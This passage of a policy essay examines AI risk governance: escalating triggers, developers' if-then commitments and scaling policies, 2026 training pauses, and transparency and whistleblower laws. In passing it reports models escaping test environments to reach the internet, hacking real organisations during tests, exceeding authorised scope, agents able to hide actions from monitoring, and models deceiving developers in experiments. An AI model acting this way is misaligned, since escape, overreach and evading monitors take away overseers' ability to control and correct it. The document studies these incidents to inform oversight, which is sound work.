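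Preparation is valuable at every growth rate in the table, including the slower one. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it still grows sixfold in 18 months, so an unprepared government that takes 18 months to act would have to set the trigger in the example at 27 hours. With a five-month delay, the trigger could be 98 hours, much closer to the assumed danger level.

### Earlier triggers and faster responses

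A government that sets its triggers earlier will act on weaker evidence and have more false alarms. A series of triggers makes false alarms less harmful. At 7 hours, the government could start inexpensive preparation, such as hiring inspectors and reserving secure computing facilities, and it could wait for a higher value before restricting developers. AI companies' own capability thresholds are similar triggers.

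The largest saving in the example comes from reducing the time to decide from nine months to one. This would require lawmakers to give an agency standing authority to impose a specified measure when a test gives a specified result. Under the 1879 law on the Thames, the agency similarly needs no new law each time it finds a neglected wall. However, an agency with standing authority might act on a faulty test result or keep restrictions in place after the reason for them has gone. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by limiting the measures it may take, requiring a repeat test and making restrictions expire unless someone renews them. A repeat test would add delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. In that time, the horizon would grow by about 4% to 8% if it doubled every four months.

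Building measures in advance shortens the last part of the delay. A developer can install stronger security before it has a model that needs it, and a government can write and rehearse an emergency procedure. Some of this work will be wasted if the danger never arrives or takes an unexpected form. The measures may also need updating far more often than a sea wall. The Thames plan's five-year checks would be much too rare for AI, because five years contain 15 doublings at the four-month rate and more than eight at the seven-month rate.

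Even a very fast response may not be enough. Some harms might follow a trigger within days, or the first clear signal might be the harm itself. Haasnoot and colleagues recognise the same limit in flood planning, where waiting for a signal can be too risky if a measure takes a long time to build and a late response would have severe consequences. For AI, this means safeguards against the fastest dangers must already be working when a developer starts to train or use a model that might pose them.

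## If-then commitments by AI developers

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that work on an AI system will stop if the system reaches a specified capability without specified safeguards in place. Flood planners use similar triggers, but in AI the company building the technology usually sets them. Until a model comes near the specified capability, the company pays for little more than testing. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who think they will never arrive can therefore support the same commitment, because they disagree only about when, or whether, the safeguards will be required.

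### One commitment taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger is that an AI model could serve as the expert adviser that most people seeking to make chemical or biological weapons lack.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | With the model's advice, a malicious novice has a substantial chance (for instance, above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
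| Test | Experiments or sets of questions that show how close the model is to this ability |
| Required safeguards | Even determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights |
| If safeguards are missing | The developer doesn't release the model or even store it, and probably pauses development before reaching the threshold |
| Who decides | The company, which may involve its board and hire outside auditors |

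Whether the commitment applies depends on the details of its threshold. Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. If a model could help a trained biologist but not that novice, the commitment would not apply.

The developer needs both safeguards because each covers a weakness in the other. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by phrasing requests to get around its training to refuse them. Anyone who steals the weights can remove that training.

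Testing is the hardest part. A decisive experiment would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and search engines, then count how many in each group produced a weapon, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that is similarly hard to handle, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024, most tests just asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is much easier than guiding a novice through months of work, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

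A developer can also leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near, which gives the developer time to install them.

### From a proposal to a public pledge

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophes that could result from people misusing AI models or from models acting against their designers' intentions. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and said every such policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These correspond to the five parts of Karnofsky's example.

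METR hoped these policies would attract both supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It suggested that if a model might cause human extinction, a developer could commit to pausing indefinitely until the science of AI safety had advanced. Some readers worried that METR would seem to be presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation, so in October 2023 it edited its text to make clear that it did not intend them as one.

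OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies took the same general approach but differed in how firmly they committed to specific safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards each level of capability required, while Google DeepMind chose them case by case.

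In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level, and in the extreme case it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

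The Seoul pledge made if-then commitments an international norm, but it left each company to choose its own thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) returned to that choice in December 2024. He also expected voluntary policies to lead to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation, perhaps within about two years.

### When tests cannot settle the question

A test may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a company then treats the model as if it had reached the threshold, rather than waiting for proof. It must apply safeguards unless it can produce evidence that the model is below the threshold.

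The rule suits the tests that companies use. While models fail easy tests, developers can easily argue that the models are safe. Once models pass those tests, that argument no longer works, although nobody has yet shown that the models are dangerous. Better experiments might take months, and without the rule, a company could release several models in that time with no added protection.

Whether the rule is sensible depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of filters costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million if the model is dangerous. The filters are worth having if the probability of danger is above 2/50, or 4%. If the required response is instead a halt that costs $30 million and prevents the same loss, the probability has to be above 60%. An unresolved test result can easily justify the filters but is much weaker grounds for the halt.

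The rule also preserves options. If later tests clear the model, the company can easily remove the filters. If it releases the model without filters and the tests later show danger, it can't take back the advice users have already received.

Taken literally, however, the rule would apply to every model. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, developers will probably never be able to rule out a capability, because different prompts, further training or better tools might reveal something the testers missed. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and two companies could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

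### Precautionary ratings in practice

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards of the third level, ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4. The safeguards included stronger measures against misuse for weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

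In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, "High" for biological and chemical risk. The rating was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity for a similar reason. It released both products with additional safeguards.

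The most serious case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reserves its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", for models that can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

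On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts had used the model to find unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system's core, and that the model had built working attacks on them. Because OpenAI had acted on the unresolved result, stricter controls were in place during the weeks when it was still collecting this evidence.

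OpenAI released Astra that month but limited access to its cybersecurity abilities. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, began to release fixes. Restricted access let some defenders use a capability that OpenAI considered too dangerous to offer to everyone.

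These ratings led to real safeguards, but none of them kept a product off the market. Supporters can argue that if-then commitments are meant to let useful work continue once the protection is ready, while sceptics can answer that the companies have not yet shown they would give up a valuable product because the protection was not ready. The record of precautionary ratings is consistent with both views.

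OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so a more capable successor to Astra could not trigger stronger safeguards by getting a higher rating. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity only about seven months after its first High one.

### The pledge to pause and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised a pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

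This was a substantial retreat, and it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and whose main terms make no exception for a close race. Anthropic could answer that the pledge let companies define their own thresholds, but that would mean the pledge required little.

Later that year, AI companies did pause some of their work. The causes were mostly different from those that the frameworks had anticipated.

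| Decision in 2026 | What led to it | Was it a pre-agreed capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks the new security controls (August) | Tests could not rule out the Critical level | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (August) | A model had escaped from its test environment | No, an incident |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests (August) | Its models had hacked real organisations during tests | Probably not |
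| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | A research model had reached the internet | No, an incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model failed internal tests of its behaviour | Apparently not |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connected the August training pause with the escape that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was dealing with Astra's possible Critical rating in the same weeks, so concern about the rating may also have contributed. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' intrusions. The timing suggests that these incidents were the cause but doesn't prove it.

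The September case is clearer. A model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI restarted training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

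GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A test led to the decision, as in an if-then commitment, but it measured whether the model followed its instructions, and the report did not mention a threshold announced beforehand by OpenAI. The decision is still the best evidence that a company will hold back a finished product for safety reasons.

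Capability thresholds missed most of these problems because they measure what a model can do, whereas the July and September incidents also depended on whether the company could contain the model. A framework could cover such failures by using incidents as triggers. For example, a company could promise that if a model reaches the internet without permission, training will stop until outside testers have checked the repairs. Staff would not have to argue during an emergency about whether to stop, and the company could not choose the conditions for restarting after learning what the delay was costing.

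OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards this. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, summarises a further statement of 18 November, in which OpenAI said it can now stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. OpenAI also said it requires "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a model's behaviour, because the burden is on the developer to justify continuing.

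The 11-day pause also weakens the claim that any halt must be drastic. OpenAI stopped its most important training work, repaired its systems and resumed. An AI company can probably tolerate short pauses with a clear purpose, but nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether it would accept one lasting a year.

### Vague and movable thresholds

Critics often object that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. Phrases such as "substantial chance" let a company decide that its new model falls just short. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, suggests using numbers. For example, if a company set the ASL-4 threshold at a risk before safeguards of 1 in 10,000 per year, the ASL-3 threshold would be a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million.

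A numerical threshold is easier to compare with the risks that society accepts from other technologies. But no one can measure a one-in-a-million yearly risk from a new AI model, so the threshold would be precise while the estimate compared with it would be vague, and outsiders might find that vagueness harder to see. A threshold that describes a task the model must not be able to complete is less elegant, but testers can check whether the model can do the task.

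Vagueness also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites laboratory games in which players must collectively contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, their contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. The games were about climate change and used small groups, so they are only suggestive. But they give companies a reason to agree on common thresholds, since each is more likely to spend money on safety if it can predict what the others will do.

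Even a clear threshold is of little use if the company moves it. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes it, allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under that version, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered Astra's risk by two levels, from critical to medium. Under the version adopted in 2025, it had to conclude that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The comparison is rough because the definitions of the levels also changed, but the later condition leaves more to judgement.

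OpenAI announced another revision of its safety rules in August 2026, just as Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. The timing invites suspicion because the existing rules were about to become expensive to follow. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so OpenAI was not simply making its rules cheaper to follow. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November.

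*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It suggests that people choosing triggers in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should stop, as if they had made those promises.

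This argument shows how easily people get used to warnings that would once have alarmed them. But it relies on imagined commitments chosen in hindsight. People in 2020 might also have chosen triggers that turned out to be harmless, and a company that could never revise its policy would have to act on those too. According to the essay itself, nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate, so its pause has no clear end.

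Companies need to be able to correct bad thresholds as they learn from experience, but they should not be free to abandon inconvenient ones. In 2023, METR asked them to avoid changing their policies in a rushed or opaque way. One way to apply this would be to let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require a public explanation and several months' notice before it loosens one. The notice period would prevent a company from loosening a threshold in the same week that a new model crossed it.

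### Companies judging themselves

In most frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model is safe enough. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that Astra's safeguards were adequate. The company stood to earn money from the release, and outsiders had limited information for checking its conclusion.

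OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating available, so it does not always judge in its own favour. But the rating did not prevent the release. The more important judgement was whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder for outsiders to assess. According to InfoQ, OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If a company relies on monitoring to justify a release, such a decline should make it less confident, and outsiders would want to know how much weight the company gave the decline.

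Outside evaluators reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

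That review is a good argument for outside checks, because it found faults that could have undermined the company's own monitoring. It also shows their limits, since outsiders can report a problem but the company still decides what to do about it. An auditor would have more influence if the commitment barred the company from releasing a model or resuming training until the auditor had confirmed the repair.

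According to Mengesha, precise triggers reduce managers' freedom to respond to competitors and weaken a company's position in negotiations with regulators, which is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt them voluntarily. Once triggers are in place, false alarms add to the pressure to relax them. Companies may therefore accept outside advice much more readily than outside vetoes.

### Competition and conditional rules in law

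A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investment to a less careful rival, and the pause may achieve little if the rival builds the same dangerous model a few months later. This is the strongest defence of Anthropic's retreat, and METR anticipated it from the beginning.

METR's solution was a narrow escape clause. A company could continue without adequate safeguards if competitors' work created an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Using the clause would therefore be embarrassing and would give governments a clear warning.

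If two companies each promised to pause only with a significant lead, neither would pause while they were level, even if each would willingly stop as long as the other did. The promises would therefore have no effect in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest.

An invented example shows why voluntary promises are fragile. Two companies reach a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each although both would prefer 3.

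If the law imposes a penalty of 2 for continuing, a company whose rival pauses gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If the rival continues, the company gets 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing, so both companies pause. But if one company is in another country where the penalty doesn't apply, it continues and gets 4, while the other pauses and gets 0. A national rule can therefore solve the problem for domestic competitors without solving it for companies in different countries.

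California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar requirements (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). These rules make it harder for a company to abandon its policy quietly but largely leave the company to choose its own thresholds. The regulation that Karnofsky hoped might come within about two years has so far arrived mainly in this weaker form.

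Lawmakers could go further by writing the condition into law. The statute would specify a capability, the body that tests for it, and what a developer must do if the result is unclear. Developers whose models stayed well below the threshold would face few new costs beyond testing, so the rule would be much cheaper than general licensing if the danger proved small. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to impose specific commitments. A law passed too soon could make poor thresholds permanent, but lawmakers could reduce that risk by keeping the main obligation in the statute and letting an agency update the thresholds at fixed intervals.

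*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong essay, proposes a conditional treaty to deal with competition between countries. States would agree now to halt dangerous development if AI reached certain capabilities. Governments that doubt the danger might sign because they would give up little unless the capabilities appeared. According to the essay, the leading powers would want to verify one another's compliance once they had signed, since none would want to stop alone.

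To verify a halt, though, inspectors would need access to data centres and secret models, and states would have to negotiate that access before anyone reached the threshold.

If-then commitments are also a poor fit for some risks. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends them mainly for disasters that developers can foresee and prevent. Harm that builds up through many small events, such as fraud or growing dependence on AI advice, may never cross a clear threshold. There will also be dangers that nobody listed. Strong security for model weights would still help with many of these, because a developer that has kept control of a model can restrict it when a new danger appears.

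## Transparency duties and whistleblower protection

A transparency duty legally requires AI developers to disclose how they build, test and protect their systems, either to the public or confidentially to a regulator. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish employees who report dangers or violations. If-then commitments depend on both, because most of the evidence that a model has reached a threshold is inside the company that built it. Both also look like good candidates for no-regret policies, since they seem to have few downsides and produce evidence needed for other decisions.

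### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, or the danger it adds to that of older computer systems.

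Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can make that evidence harder to obtain. Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Other harms are hard to study in a laboratory or have no precedent, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

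Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They object that the article by the seventeen researchers did not disclose that five of them had ties to AI companies. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because people who know little have more to learn from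 what companies disclose.

The two sides partly agree. By 2025, Bommasani's group was recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. California's recent legislation shows how their positions can be reconciled. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut their systems down. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

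Newsom then commissioned a report from a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen researchers. The legislature based a narrower bill, SB 53, on some of the report's recommendations. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced the signing on 29 September 2025 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom had rejected a mainly substantive bill for lack of evidence, and a year later he accepted a process bill. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, although the second bill was also easier to accept because it demanded much less.

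### Fifteen objectives and what has changed

Casper and colleagues list 15 things that governments could do to produce more evidence without first deciding which AI risks are real:

- **Institutions:** set up a public institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- **Documentation:** make developers register their most advanced models and document the models' intended uses, risks, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. This group also includes internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, and reports on what happens after release.
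- **Accountability:** give regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- **Other sources of information:** label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require incident reports.

In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions against this list, the European Union had adopted nine of the objectives fully and five partly, while South Korea and China had each fully adopted three. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had a government AI institute but had enacted nothing else on the list, and Brazil's measures were still proposals. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

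The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because two American states have since passed laws. By the same checklist, California now covers at least internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security practices, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, some only in part. The federal government has done much less. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report on large models and computing resources, but the rule relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

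### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, decides which safeguards to apply, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making an important change, publish the new version with a justification.

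A developer must also publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

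SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

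New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

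These provisions give New York's regulator more information and power. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, a large developer must describe its practices "in detail". It may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts, which it must renew at least every two years. Unlike a licence, this requires the developer only to provide information and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules requiring further disclosures without the state having to pass another law.

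In the European Union, transparency duties come from the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public. The act presumes that a model may pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as how many businesses use a model. Companies that sign the chapter send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they publish summaries only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk.

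| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, released or operated in New York | Developers of models that may pose systemic risk, normally above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where needed |
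| Sent to a regulator | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Full framework and model reports |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 under the act as first passed |

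All three systems also require developers to report serious incidents, but the penalties differ. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $300 million.

### Publishing and confidential reporting

Published information reaches people whom a regulator might not think to consult. Academics can check a company's methods, journalists can compare its promises with its conduct, and rival developers can copy a good safeguard. Publishing a policy also makes it embarrassing for a company to weaken it later. But a company will not, and should not, publish a detailed account of how its model could help someone attack a power grid.

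Confidential reports can include such details and can also cover unreleased models. Under both state laws, a company doesn't have to publish a model report until it makes the model available to others. If it uses a powerful model only for its own research, the confidential summary may be the only official notice of the danger.

A confidential report is useful only if a competent official reads it and can respond. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but does not require it to review the summaries of internal risk. The law also provides for passing incident and whistleblower reports to other authorities, but not these summaries. New York's office may pass both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies. In terms of the earlier monitoring example, California has made itself more likely to receive a signal but has done less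 to ensure that someone acts on it.

Some information should go to both the public and the regulator, in different forms. A developer could tell the public that its model failed a security test and when it expects to fix the fault, while giving the regulator the technical details. The public could then check whether the developer met that date without learning how to exploit the fault.

### Whistleblower protection

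Written reports are reliable only if the people who write them are honest. Employees may know that a test was rushed or that managers left out a bad result, and a regulator has few other ways to find out. Companies are also less likely to leave things out if someone might report it.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees, or using contracts to silence them, when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made the report on the investigation every month and inform directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

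The law makes retaliation fairly easy to challenge in court. An employee who has been dismissed, for example, first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins.

The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains a company's servers and notices a model copying files to an outside computer may not qualify, because safety may not be part of her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected violation of the law, but some dangerous conduct is legal. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the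 bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill some of these gaps. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations. It would also cover former as well as current employees, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. Grassley is concerned that AI companies use severance and nondisclosure agreements to discourage people from speaking to the government. Former employees are valuable witnesses because they know how the company works and no longer depend on it for a salary.

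LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that the bill would protect employees who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company punished them for it, they could get their job back and twice their lost pay. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed the support of 22 organisations. But by June 2026 the bill had made no recorded progress since it was referred to a committee on 15 May 2025.

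Whistleblower protection comes closer than most measures to passing the strict no-regret test. It places little burden on a developer unless someone makes a report, and it can expose ordinary misconduct even if AI proves harmless. However, an employee may misunderstand a test result, report a danger that doesn't exist or reveal a secret to the wrong person. SB 53 limits these risks by requiring reasonable grounds for belief and by protecting reports to authorities and responsible colleagues, but not to the press. The federal bill's broader coverage would probably increase both valuable and mistaken reports.

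### Whether disclosure is really cheap

Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, but give no estimates in dollars or staff time. For a rule that makes companies register models above a certain size, they call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the large-scale risks of AI. But registration would prevent only a small part of those risks, so the cost should be compared with that part.

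A calculation with invented figures shows what the claim requires. Suppose ten large developers each need 20 extra staff at $300,000 a year to comply, for a total of $60 million a year. If the only benefit were to prevent incidents that cause $1 billion of damage, the duties would have to reduce the yearly chance of such an incident by 6 percentage points to break even, which is a large reduction to expect from paperwork. If the incident would cause $100 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be enough.

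The extra cost may be much smaller because large developers already do most of this work. Many had published safety frameworks before the laws passed. Both state laws also accept, in place of a separate document, a "system card", the technical report that companies often publish with a new model. If companies would have employed nine-tenths of the staff anyway, the extra cost falls to $6 million. But the benefit is also smaller, because a law that requires companies to do what they already do produces little new information.

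The laws improve transparency most where companies would otherwise stop disclosing information or where some disclose less than others. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major AI companies, found that most did a poor job of explaining how they reduce risks. They were least open about how people use their models after release. Neither state law requires regular reports on actual use, so both miss the area where companies disclose least. Lawmakers could ask each developer for a short yearly summary of how people use its models, which would add some cost but provide information that companies rarely volunteer.

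The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. The hypothetical $6 million cost would be about 1.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and about 0.01% for one with $50 billion in revenue. But a small company exempt from those duties could still build a dangerous model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

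Lawmakers also kept the cost down by amending the bill in response to opposition. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal risk confidential. Two business groups still opposed the bill and three others wanted further changes, while Anthropic supported it. The analysis describes the result as "very light-touch". Some of these changes saved companies money by making the information less reliable, so a low compliance cost is not enough to show that a transparency law is worth having.

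SB 53 is therefore a low-regret measure on any reasonable estimate. Whether it is also no-regret depends on its benefits if AI turns out to be benign. The legislature expected greater transparency to improve competition and public trust, and it might also help customers compare products. Even at a modest valuation, these benefits could exceed $6 million a year, but they could easily fall short of $60 million.

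### Selective and empty reports

A company can obey a disclosure law and still reveal very little. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they test their models but sets no standards for the tests. New York improves on this by requiring detail, but a company can describe a weak test in detail. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security", and an impressive report based on poor tests could do the same.

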